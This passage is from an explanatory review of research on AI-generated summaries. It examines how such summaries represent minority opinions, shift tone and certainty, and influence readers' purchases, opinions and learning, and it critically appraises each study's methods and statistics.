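The measures are formally defined, so anyone could apply them to another consultation, but the scores cover only two summaries. Mahajan also argues for broader claims that these scores don't test. One is a "trilemma" in which a government can have only two of scale, efficiency and accountability unless it adds tools for measuring representation. Another is that machine summarizing by its nature favors views compatible with consensus. The Canadian case can't settle that, because both machines and people shaped the summaries. Language models sorted the responses, people reviewed the results at several stages, and the government used those results in drafting its report. There was also no summary written entirely by people for comparison.

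The exclusion rates of 16.9 and 15.3 percent follow almost directly from how exclusion is defined. In any set of scores that follows a bell curve, about 16 percent fall more than one standard deviation below the average, so an excellent summary could have had similar rates.

Mahajan also considers high precision with low recall "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but any short, faithful summary would show the same pattern. The education responses contained 2,272 different key phrases, and six sentences can hold only a small fraction of them. A summary that copied six responses word for word would have 100 percent precision but still very low recall.

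The comparison with random responses is more informative, since both official summaries did worse than six randomly drawn responses usually would. Style may account for some of the difference, because a member of the public's response probably resembles other responses in tone and wording more than official prose does, even when the official prose includes more of the ideas in those responses.

The strongest evidence is that the share of people with low coverage varied widely with what they said. Mahajan's software sorted the responses into clusters by meaning, and another model named each cluster. In the cluster about distrust of technology and oversight, 88 percent of people fell below the exclusion line, as did 79 percent of those criticizing educational technology, but nobody did in the cluster about workforce skills. The definition can't explain differences that large, and broadly the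 same clusters were at a disadvantage when two other embedding models were used.

However, dissent does not fully explain the pattern. Fewer than 1 percent of people skeptical of AI in education fell below the line. Half of those in a cluster named "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" did, even though the official summary of that topic opens with the importance of transparency. This suggests that either the cluster's name fits it poorly or the measure sometimes misses views that are in the summary.

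Mahajan accepts that coverage can't distinguish an omitted opinion from one that has been fairly generalized. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the similarity is only moderate, even though the summary includes the concern. Low scores should be used to identify responses that a person then compares with the summary.

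The audit also found lower coverage for people who wrote briefly and slightly higher coverage for those who used assertive language. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, those excluded on one were much more likely to be excluded on the other. If this isn't just an effect of how embeddings handle short texts, it is a serious problem, because summarizers would represent some people poorly on any subject.

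### When algorithms represented people better than moderators

None of this shows that a person would have done better. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the few direct comparisons. The researchers studied 12 sessions in which members of the public discussed political reform or AI in small groups and proposed questions for a panel of experts. There was time for only 7 to 11 questions, which a moderator had chosen. The researchers compared the moderators' lists with lists written by GPT-4o and lists an optimization program selected from the participants' own questions.

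They judged the lists by justified representation, a standard from the theory of voting. If *n* people share *k* questions, any group of at least *n*/*k* people who want the same thing should get at least one question. With 57 participants and eight questions, for example, any like-minded group of eight or more should get one.

A group has grounds for complaint if some proposed question would suit every member better than any question on the list suits any member. The score is the size of the largest such group divided by *n*/*k*. Scores below 1 meet the standard, and lower is better. To estimate how well a question suited a person, the researchers measured its similarity to the question that person had proposed.

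The moderators' lists fell short of the standard in six of the 12 sessions. GPT-4o wrote 100 lists for each session, and their average score fell short in three. That average was better than the moderator's score in ten sessions, though only negligibly in two of them. The optimization program met the standard and beat the moderator in every session. Its lists also used people's own words, which participants may trust more than a model's rewording.

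The optimization program had an advantage because it searched for the list that scored best on the same measure the researchers used to judge it. GPT-4o had no such advantage on average, so its result is more informative. But the moderators weren't trying to maximize this score either. They may have preferred questions that the experts could answer well or that would lead to a lively discussion. Nobody asked the participants which list they would have chosen.

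Justified representation also protects minorities only weakly. For a three-sentence summary of the street thread, it protects only groups of 34 or more. A summary that presented only support for the closure would pass with a score of 0.9, although it ignored 40 of the 100 commenters. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that two very popular opinions alone can satisfy the standard for a list of seven, which leaves the other five places open to any opinion.

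The Habermas Machine, an LLM system, drafts a statement for a group, collects the members' ratings and revises the draft. Participants rated its statements more highly than those of human mediators. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that such ratings can't show whether a group has reasoned its way to common ground or has received a wording everybody finds acceptable. This is a particular problem for minorities, who may accept a vague statement that leaves out what they most wanted to say.

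### What should a summary be compared with?

A perfect summary is a useful standard for faithfulness but less useful for representation. Even when 100 comments fall into three clear positions, giving each position space in proportion to its number of comments produces a different summary from giving all three equal space. Someone has to choose a rule before anyone can call a summary perfect.

A human editor is the right comparison when a person would otherwise do the work, as in a government consultation, but researchers rarely make it. None of the tests described above, which covered product reviews, public opinions and parliamentary debates, included summaries of the same material written by people. They can therefore show that models treat groups unequally, but not that replacing the models with people would help. The results from expert panels suggest that using people might not help.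 Officials reading thousands of responses get tired, and they may have their own views about which ones deserve attention.

Without a summary, someone scrolling past a comment thread would usually read only the top few comments. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) notes that most work on ranking comments aims to improve the quality of conversation and does not guarantee that different viewpoints appear. A reader who saw five random comments from the street thread would have a 58 percent chance of seeing none that mentioned weekends. Ranking by likes would probably make that worse, because a comment supporting the closure would likely appeal to 60 people and one proposing weekends to 10.

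No published study seems to have compared how well summaries and top comments represent a thread. An ordinary summary may well do better, even if it underrepresents minority opinions. But five top comments are shown as the views of five named people, and a reader can see that there are 95 more. A summary that begins "Commenters say" implies that it covers all 100, so leaving out the weekend group misleads readers in a way that showing five comments does not.

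## Do summaries change the tone and certainty of what was said?

Language models often change the tone of a text when they summarize it. In one large test, the summary's tone differed from the source's in 22 to 26 percent of cases, depending on which models the average includes, though measurement errors probably account for part of that. Models also tend to state research findings more broadly than the original papers did.

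A summary can mislead in these ways without stating anything false. Suppose a resident writes after a trial closure of the main street, "The first week was chaos, but by the end I rather liked it, and on our block the traffic fell." The summaries "A resident described the first week as chaos" and "A resident came to like the closure" are both accurate, but they leave opposite impressions. "Traffic fell during the closure" drops "on our block", which turns an observation about one block into a claim about the whole street. A strict checker should mark that claim as unsupported, but a lenient one might pass it because the resident wrote that traffic fell.

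### Measuring a change of tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Each summary covered one review or one interview. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labeled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change fraction is the share of summaries whose label differs from the label of their source:

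φ = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> I(c<sub>i</sub> ≠ s<sub>i</sub>)

Here n is the number of texts, c<sub>i</sub> is the label of source i and s<sub>i</sub> is the label of its summary. I equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Averaged over the four models and both kinds of text, the labels differed in 21.86 percent of cases.

The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, gives a higher figure, 26.42 percent. The whole increase comes from two newer models that the researchers added, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the tone of about 27 percent of the reviews and 44 percent of the interviews. All six models are now old, and most were small even when new. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a leading model of 2026, but the Qwen and Gemma results are a reason not to assume that newer models do better.

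The study also measured whether summaries favored the beginning of a text. This can affect tone, for instance when a review opens with praise and ends with complaints. The researchers split each source into thirds and used embeddings to measure how similar the summary was to each third. The primacy score is the share of summaries that are clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle:

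ψ = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> I(b<sub>i</sub> > m<sub>i</sub> + 0.05)

Here b<sub>i</sub> and m<sub>i</sub> are the similarities of summary i to the beginning and the middle. The average was 5.94 percent for the original four models and 10.12 percent for all six.

This score is harder to interpret than the first one. People often name the product and give their verdict at the start of a review, so a good summary might well resemble the start more than the middle. The researchers argued that every part of an interview is equally valid. The area chair who weighed the peer reviews of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* disagreed: "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

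### Which way the tone moved

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reported that the models tend to "lean positive". For reviews, the study's figures for the original four models don't support this. The table totals the shifts in each direction.

| Model | Reviews, more positive | Reviews, less positive | Interviews, more positive | Interviews, less positive |
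|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

For three of the models, the positive and negative shifts in reviews nearly cancelled out, but Phi-3-mini made reviews less positive far more often than it made them more positive. Interviews became slightly more positive overall, mostly because negative ones became neutral.

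The models made the tone neutral more often than they made it more positive. When a summary changed the tone, the result was neutral in roughly two-thirds or more of cases for reviews and just over half for interviews. The most common change to a review was from positive to neutral. Only about 4 percent of the review summaries made a neutral or negative review sound positive.

### How much of the change is real?

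The model that assigns the labels, GPT-4o-mini, makes mistakes. When Alessa and colleagues checked it against the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews, it was right 92 percent of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary of that review were independent, the two labels would differ about 15 percent of the time even if every summary preserved the tone perfectly. For three of the four original models, the labels differed on between 14.5 and 16 percent of reviews.

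The true effect is probably not zero, though. If the judge misclassifies a review, it is likely to misclassify the summary in the same way, so the errors would partly cancel out. Some of the 8 percent may also be cases where the customer's star rating didn't match the text. Judge error of this size can't easily explain rates above 25 percent. The reported figures are best treated as upper estimates.

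Mixed reviews are especially hard to classify with only three labels. One customer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and price, complained about its storage and battery, and was returning it. The summary by GPT-3.5-turbo kept some of the praise, most of the complaints and the return, but left out that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, although the customer's verdict was the same in both. ScienceBlog, however, wrote that the summary played down the complaints.

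The choice of customer reviews may also have raised the rates. The preprint of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* describes them as a random sample, but the researchers told peer reviewers that they had picked the 1,000 longest ones that fit the models' limits. These averaged 2,180 tokens, or very roughly 1,600 words. Few customers write that much, and those who do probably have mixed feelings more often than those who write two lines.

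### The purchase experiment

The published study also tested whether a change of tone affects what people would buy. Seventy people read either original reviews or summaries of them for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for those who read the originals. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

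The study's abstract describes people as 32 percent more likely to buy. The difference is about 31 percentage points, which means people were 60 percent more likely to buy. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The study's statistical test appears to treat every choice as independent, although each person made several. But even if each person had made only one choice, a gap that large between two groups of 35 would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

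Although the summaries increased buying, the experiment can't show whether review summaries do so overall, because the researchers used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. UC San Diego adds that they chose extreme examples. Among the original four models, only about one review summary in 25 made such a shift. If each of those raised the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points and all other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be a little over one point. The same models more often turned praise into neutral prose, which might have lowered sales.

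The experiment also had no group that read accurate summaries. The summaries were shorter than the reviews as well as more positive, so some of the effect could have come from leaving out distracting detail. Live Science treats the result as a sign that people trust AI more than they admit, but people who read that a headlamp is excellent have a good reason to want it, whoever wrote the text. The 60 percent hallucination rate that the article reports for questions about the reviews comes from a separate part of the study, in which models judged whether recent news items were true.

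### Summaries of many reviews

Summaries on websites usually combine many reviews, and the evidence suggests that these summaries are more positive than the reviews themselves. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews from the previous year. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.94 for the summaries and 0.71 for the reviews. The gap was largest for hotels with few reviews and for those rated about 2.5 to 3 stars, where travelers most need a warning.

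Some of this gap is probably an artifact. Quan and Shen measured sentiment with VADER, a program that adds up the scores of the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total, t, to t/√(t² + 15). Because VADER adds the scores instead of averaging them, a text with more compliments gets a higher score even if each compliment is just as mild. Two reviews that score 0.7 each would score about 0.89 if they were joined into one text. A summary that fairly listed what guests liked could therefore score well above the average review. TripAdvisor's summaries may also draw on reviews older than a year.

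The finding is still plausible. Weibo's summaries were also more positive than the posts they summarized, and both products condense many texts into one. If most guests liked a hotel, a summary can leave out the few who found mold in the bathroom, making it more positive than the average review. Counting how many of the common complaints about low-rated hotels appear in their summaries would be a better test than another sentiment score.

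In a field experiment reported in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers on a car-selling website in Asia to different review summaries or to none. Some summaries listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, while others listed only strengths. Among shoppers whose summaries had no label naming an author, those who saw only strengths asked for a dealer appointment for 2.70 percent of the cars they viewed, compared with 2.51 percent for those who saw both.

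The difference is statistically significant but far smaller than the 31 points in the San Diego experiment. These shoppers could read the full reviews, and they had good reason to, since the average car cost about $62,000. The two groups bought 85 and 70 cars, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few sales, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on purchases.

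### Findings that grow in the retelling

A summary can also make a finding sound more certain or more general. If a paper reports that a drug "reduced pain in 120 adults with arthritis", a summary might say that the drug "reduces arthritis pain". This omits the number of patients and changes the past tense to the present, which suggests that the drug works in general. A summary that says "patients with arthritis should take the drug" goes further and turns the result into advice.

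*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalized more broadly than the originals, even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all the models tested predate the leading models of late 2026.

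A summary can sometimes reasonably make a broader claim than the study it describes. Researchers test a drug on 120 people because they hope to learn about everyone with the disease, and a summary has to leave out some conditions of the trial. But whether the result extends to other patients depends on the evidence. When a model changes the past tense to the present, the summary extends the result without giving a reason, and readers can't tell that the claim has been broadened.

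When the model wrote of "hatred for white people" in a life-story summary, it added a feeling to explain events that the interviewee had only described. Like the change from "reduced" to "reduces", this replaced an observation with a conclusion somebody might draw from it. A patient can check the drug summary by looking up the trial, but a reader of the life story would have to ask the interviewee.

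### Don't people do the same?

Journalists write headlines stronger than their articles, and scientists write abstracts stronger than their results. A reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* objected that the study never compared its models with human summarizers, and added that a slight shift in tone can be reasonable editorial judgment. The researchers accepted that they couldn't say whether people would do better, but replied that companies use models at a scale where hiring people isn't feasible, so the models should be judged on whether their own error rates are acceptable.

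That is a fair answer for a website with millions of reviews, but less so for news and science, where people already write the summaries. In studies that compared human and machine summaries, people mostly did better. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

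Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will overestimate the difference. If 20 percent of the human summaries had contained a broad generalization, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55 percent of the models' summaries did, which is still a large gap but less than a threefold one.

Paper Notes' *Frame In, Frame Out* describes a 2026 study of one-sentence news summaries. The study used a panel of language models, calibrated against experts, to detect framing. Several of the more capable models framed the news more often than human writers did. This wording suggests that others didn't, so the choice of model may matter as much as the choice between a model and a person.

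### Can instructions or software keep the tone?

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, 15 of them for summaries. The simplest, a self-awareness prompt, tells the model to preserve the original sentiment and cover the whole text. Weighted summaries, the precaution against position bias mentioned earlier, treat the beginning, middle and end of the text separately. Weighted token decoding changes which words the model chooses as it writes, mainly by making negative words less likely. The table shows the share of summaries that changed the tone with each of these methods.

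| Model and texts | No remedy | Self-awareness prompt | Weighted summaries | Weighted token decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reviews | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | 14.9% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 18.9% |
| Phi-3-mini, reviews | 34.5% | 25.5% | 22.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, interviews | 21.9% | 21.0% | 26.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | 22.1% | 20.9% | 29.4% | 29.6% |
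| Phi-3-mini, interviews | 26.2% | 24.9% | 27.8% | 28.9% |

No remedy worked for every model and task. All 15 helped Phi-3-mini with reviews, where it had the most room to improve, but all 15 made Llama-3.2-3B worse at the same task. The self-awareness prompt helped all three models with interviews, by about one percentage point each. It costs almost nothing, so it may be worth using for interviews, but a company would first have to check that it didn't make its own model worse, as it did with Llama-3.2-3B on reviews.

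The researchers single out weighted token decoding as the most effective remedy for framing because it gave Llama-3-8B its lowest framing rate on reviews. The improvement was nine reviews in a thousand, which could be chance. The method also pushes every summary in the same direction. This could help a model that makes reviews sound too harsh, but if a hotel site's summaries were already too kind, it would remove even more complaints.

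The remedies for primacy worked even less well. When Llama-3-8B summarized reviews, all 15 remedies raised the primacy score, from 7 percent to between 11.5 and 22.9 percent. It would be surprising if so many different methods all strengthened the same bias, so something else they shared, such as longer summaries or a different basic instruction, may have raised the score.

The other three remedies were for the news fact-checking test. Asking models to state how confident they were helped the two smallest models. On recent news, the share of cases in which Phi-3-mini recognized both a true item and its negated version rose from 8 to 29 percent, and the share for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 15 to 23 percent. Llama-3-8B got slightly worse.

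A more targeted approach is to protect particular words. AlgoSoc's *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) describes a method for keeping the morally charged terms a journalist chose or quoted. It reports that the method does this better than existing ones without lowering the summaries' overall quality. If an article calls a killing a "massacre", the summary would keep that word rather than replace it with a neutral one. This preserves the journalist's judgment, even when a reader would have preferred the plain facts.

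## Do summaries change what readers believe?

Summaries can shift readers' opinions, but usually not by much. In the largest experiment, people who saw a one-sided summary on a search page moved toward its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In another experiment, summaries written in response to a neutral request had roughly half that effect, though the evidence for that effect is weaker.

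Summaries also affect what people learn. Readers remembered more facts from machine-written history summaries than from Wikipedia, but people who researched a topic with a chatbot gained shallower knowledge than people who used a search engine. Participants in the experiments answered questions soon after reading, so nobody knows how long any of these effects last.

### One-sided summaries on a search page

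In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word summary headed "AI Overview" at the top or in the middle of the page, while the rest saw only the results.

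Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to write summaries that stressed only the benefits or only the harms, using only information already in the results. The benefit summary for raw milk described its effects on digestion, allergies, immunity and nutrition favorably and mentioned no risks.

Participants then rated the topic on six-point scales, such as one from harmful to beneficial. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a benefit summary gave ratings 0.375 points higher, and those who saw a harm summary gave ratings 0.398 points lower.

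To judge whether 0.375 points is a lot, researchers compare it with how much people's ratings differ anyway. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here was about 1.5 points, so *d* was 0.25. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 60 percent of the people who saw a benefit summary were more favorable than the average person who saw none. With no effect, the figure would have been 50 percent. By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because *d* doesn't depend on the rating scale, researchers can also use it to compare experiments that asked different questions.

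The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people toward its own position, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward the topic | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to act, such as drinking raw milk | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on related policies | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Xu and colleagues combined the benefit and harm groups in their main test, which is why they report that summaries influenced all three outcomes. When analyzed separately, the benefit summaries had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. Harm summaries may be more persuasive on those two outcomes, but the difference could also be due to chance.

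Attitudes differed by about half a standard deviation between people who saw a benefit summary and people who saw a harm summary, although everyone was shown the same twelve results. This is probably the more relevant comparison for a company deciding how its summarizer should present a disputed topic, since the realistic alternative to one summary is often a different summary.

Placement mattered less. The published averages imply that a summary in the middle of the page moved attitudes by about 0.3 points and one at the top by about 0.5. Chance could easily explain this difference for all but the harm summaries. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. It might matter more on a real search page, where many people never scroll to the middle.

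The averages also include people who paid no attention to the summary. Of the 1,608 people who had a summary on their page, about 1,200 rated its usefulness, and only those who said they had noticed and read it were counted in that group. If the other quarter really skipped it, the effect on those who read it was probably somewhat larger than 0.25.

Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. That is plausible, but Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity after showing the page, so the summary could have changed the answers. The paper also calls some patterns marginally significant even though they would arise by chance about one time in seven, and most researchers would not count those as findings.

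The main limit is that nobody in the experiment saw a balanced summary, so the results can't show whether an ordinary search summary, which might mention both the nutrients and the bacteria in raw milk, would change people's views at all. Such a summary might even make strong views more moderate. The experiment also didn't include a one-sided summary by a human writer, which might have been just as persuasive, so the results give no reason to think the text persuaded people because a machine wrote it.

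### Percentages and narratives above a thread

Comment threads can present disputed facts, as search pages do, but they also show readers what other people think. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of summarizing those opinions. One was a short text describing the main opinions, and the other showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed.

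The 144 participants, all in the United States, read simulated Reddit-style threads on political topics. GPT-4.5 wrote the comments for six threads, some civil and some toxic, in which commenters held strong views for or against the topic. Participants saw the summary before the comments.

Percentages made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Narrative summaries, by contrast, made polarized threads look more balanced than they were, and people who read them changed their opinions less.

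A narrative summary of the street thread, where 60 commenters were in favor and 30 against, could create that impression. It might read, "Supporters look forward to a safer street, while opponents fear for local shops." Like the equal treatment of views described earlier, this wording doesn't show how many people hold each view.

Percentages correct that impression, but readers may give them too much weight. Even when it is accurate to say that two-thirds of commenters taking a side support the closure, commenters are not a random sample of the town, and a majority of them can be wrong about whether the shops will suffer. The percentage may also be unreliable. If a product estimated it from nine posts, the average number Weibo's system used, it could easily be 30 percentage points off.

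It isn't clear that the narrative summaries did harm. Without them, readers would have moved further toward a crowd of strangers with strong opinions, and resisting that pull could be good. But they resisted it partly because they had a false picture of the discussion. The summaries would mislead a reader who wants to know what the town thinks, though they might help one who is deciding whether the plan is sensible.

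These findings are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size, and they come from a fairly small experiment. Govers and colleagues fixed the reading time, and the threads lacked the friends, running jokes and repeated encounters of a real forum. The summaries had no significant effect on how willing people were to join in, whereas *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found an effect on participation.

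### Can a neutral request produce a persuasive summary?

Xu and colleagues asked for slanted summaries. Most people don't, so it matters whether a summary can influence them when nobody intended it to.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two events from American history. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of 1968 student protests by the Third World Liberation Front, which wanted universities to teach the histories of ethnic minorities.

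The researchers randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read one of four versions of both events. The first came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, they asked the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of survey answers expressing those views. All the summaries were factually accurate but framed the events differently.

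After each text, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use their curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average score | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | 0.14 |
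| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The deliberately liberal version had about the same effect as Xu's one-sided search summaries, and it shifted the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. The conservative version had a clear effect only on conservative readers. The default version shifted opinions by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

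The default result is the most interesting of the three because it concerns ordinary use, but it is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. This alone would not mean much, because effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. But a further analysis comparing the evidence for no effect with the evidence for some effect moderately favored no effect in each group. An average shift across everyone is hard to reconcile with no shift in any of the three groups, so at least one of these results is probably misleading.

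The experiment also had no group that answered the questions without reading a text first, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o made readers more liberal or Wikipedia made them more conservative. It shows only that the two sources left people with slightly different opinions. That difference still matters if summaries replace visits to Wikipedia, but it doesn't establish which text was closer to neutral.

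The study also tested only two events, and a different pair might have produced a larger effect, or none. The researchers checked a wider range of similar events and found that GPT-4o usually gave its summaries a liberal framing, even with a simpler instruction, but they didn't test whether those summaries changed anyone's mind. GPT-4o is now an old model, and others may lean less or in a different direction.

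The researchers chose events that few Americans know well, which probably made an effect easier to find. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. He had half expected to find no effect even with the obscure events. Xu and colleagues similarly found that their benefit summaries had the most influence on people who knew little about the topic.

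This could make summaries of local news and minor controversies more influential than summaries of national politics. Someone who has followed the abortion debate for twenty years won't change sides because of a three-sentence summary, but someone who has never thought about a local street closure may have no other information to weigh against it.

### Remembering more facts

The same summaries helped people remember the facts. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on factual recall. The larger one used the same two events, four versions and number of participants as the study of opinions, so both sets of results appear to come from one experiment.

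In the smaller experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a GPT-4o summary or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. Those who read the summary answered more questions correctly, with an effect size of 0.48. In the larger experiment, readers of the default summaries outscored Wikipedia readers by the same effect size. If scores followed a bell curve, about 68 percent of the summary readers scored higher than the average Wikipedia reader.

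That advantage is large enough to matter, and it held for men and women and at every level of income, education and digital skill. The estimate for Black participants was positive but too uncertain to rely on, because there were only 115 of them. Readers of the politically slanted summaries also remembered more than Wikipedia readers, so a text can teach people facts and shift their opinions at the same time.

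The smaller experiment gave the machine an unfair advantage because the researchers had included the quiz questions and their answers in the instructions for the summary. For the larger experiment, they wrote the texts first and then had ChatGPT produce questions that could be answered from every version. A model might still produce more questions about the facts its own prose states most clearly, but the researchers checked the questions by hand.

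The summaries may simply have been easier to read. Karell and colleagues found that the summaries tended to have shorter sentences than the Wikipedia articles and scored better on standard readability measures. Wikipedia's writers also weren't trying to write a short introduction for someone about to take a quiz, and the researchers had cut the articles to the length of the summaries. A good human writer given the same task might have done as well as GPT-4o or better.

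Other experiments also found gains. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of studies that recorded where people looked, found clearer benefits from generated summaries than from the other learning aids it covered. In one experiment with educational videos, people who had a written summary or a mind map did better on an immediate test than people who had neither. But those summaries supplemented the original material, whereas people often read a summary above a comment thread instead of the thread itself.

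### Understanding less deeply

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reached a less favorable conclusion from seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from either a chatbot's answers or web search, then wrote advice on it for a friend.

People who had used the chatbot reported shallower knowledge and felt less invested in what they wrote. Their advice was sparser and less original. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* explains that human judges and text-analysis software, as well as the participants themselves, assessed the depth of what people had learned.

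In one experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the advice based on a chatbot less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

The difference remained in some experiments even when both groups received identical facts, so less information from the chatbot can't be the only explanation. It also remained when the chatbot's answers included live web links. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to the format. In their view, people using a search engine develop understanding by opening pages, comparing them and working out how they fit together, and people reading a summary don't have to do that work.

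If they are right, the loss comes from the convenience that makes summaries attractive, so a more accurate summarizer wouldn't solve the problem, and neither would links that readers have no reason to open.

The participants were learning because an experiment asked them to, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that results may differ for people with a personal stake in the subject. A patient deciding about surgery might read beyond the summary, while somebody idly curious might stop after the first search result. The experiments also assigned the method, so they can't show what happens when people choose a chatbot for quick facts and a search engine for things they care about.

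These results don't really contradict the ones on history. Karell and colleagues compared two finished texts of similar length and asked readers about facts stated in both. Neither group had to search. Melumad and Yun compared reading a finished text with finding and combining several, and judged people on what they could do with the knowledge. A person can remember that 65,000 workers went on strike in Seattle and still have nothing interesting to say about why.

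A summary's effect on a reader's knowledge therefore depends on what they would have read otherwise. Someone who would have read one long article may learn as many facts from a clear summary in less time. Someone who would have read forty comments and noticed that the shopkeepers and the parents were worried about different things may come away from the summary with a poorer understanding. Many people would have read nothing, and for them even shallow knowledge is a gain.

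### Do labels help?

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that it is difficult for readers to protect themselves from a slanted summary by noticing the slant. The study used full rewrites of an article, not summaries, but the changes in tone and emphasis were of the same kind.

The researchers began with a news report about local emergency managers who were no longer counting on help from FEMA, the American disaster agency. Language models rewrote it in four versions, which combined either neutral or highly emotional language with either several perspectives or only one. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original. None of the readers knew yet that a model had changed the text.

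Readers did not rate the one-sided versions as noticeably more biased than the original. On a seven-point scale, the average bias ratings were 5.0 for the original, 5.02 for the neutral one-sided version and 5.16 for the emotional one-sided version. Trust hardly varied either. The emotional language did affect how readers felt. Disgust, for instance, rose from 2.62 to 3.36 on a five-point scale.

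This experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed smaller ones. Some ratings may also have been careless. The researchers discarded the written comments of 115 of the 225 participants because they were copied, off topic, apparently machine-written or otherwise unusable, but kept the same people's ratings. Careless ratings would make all the versions look more alike.

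The researchers then told participants that a language model had altered the article, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. According to the study's abstract, disclosure "modestly improved trustworthiness", but in the results section average trust fell by about 0.26 points, an effect size of 0.21. Trust rose only for the neutral, balanced version and fell for the other three.

Even the small drop is uncertain. The test that found it treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, and another analysis in the same study found no reliable effect of disclosure. If trust did fall, the label may not have been the cause, because participants could now also compare the rewrite with the original and see what was missing. Khatiwada and colleagues had no group that received only the label, so they could not separate the two effects.

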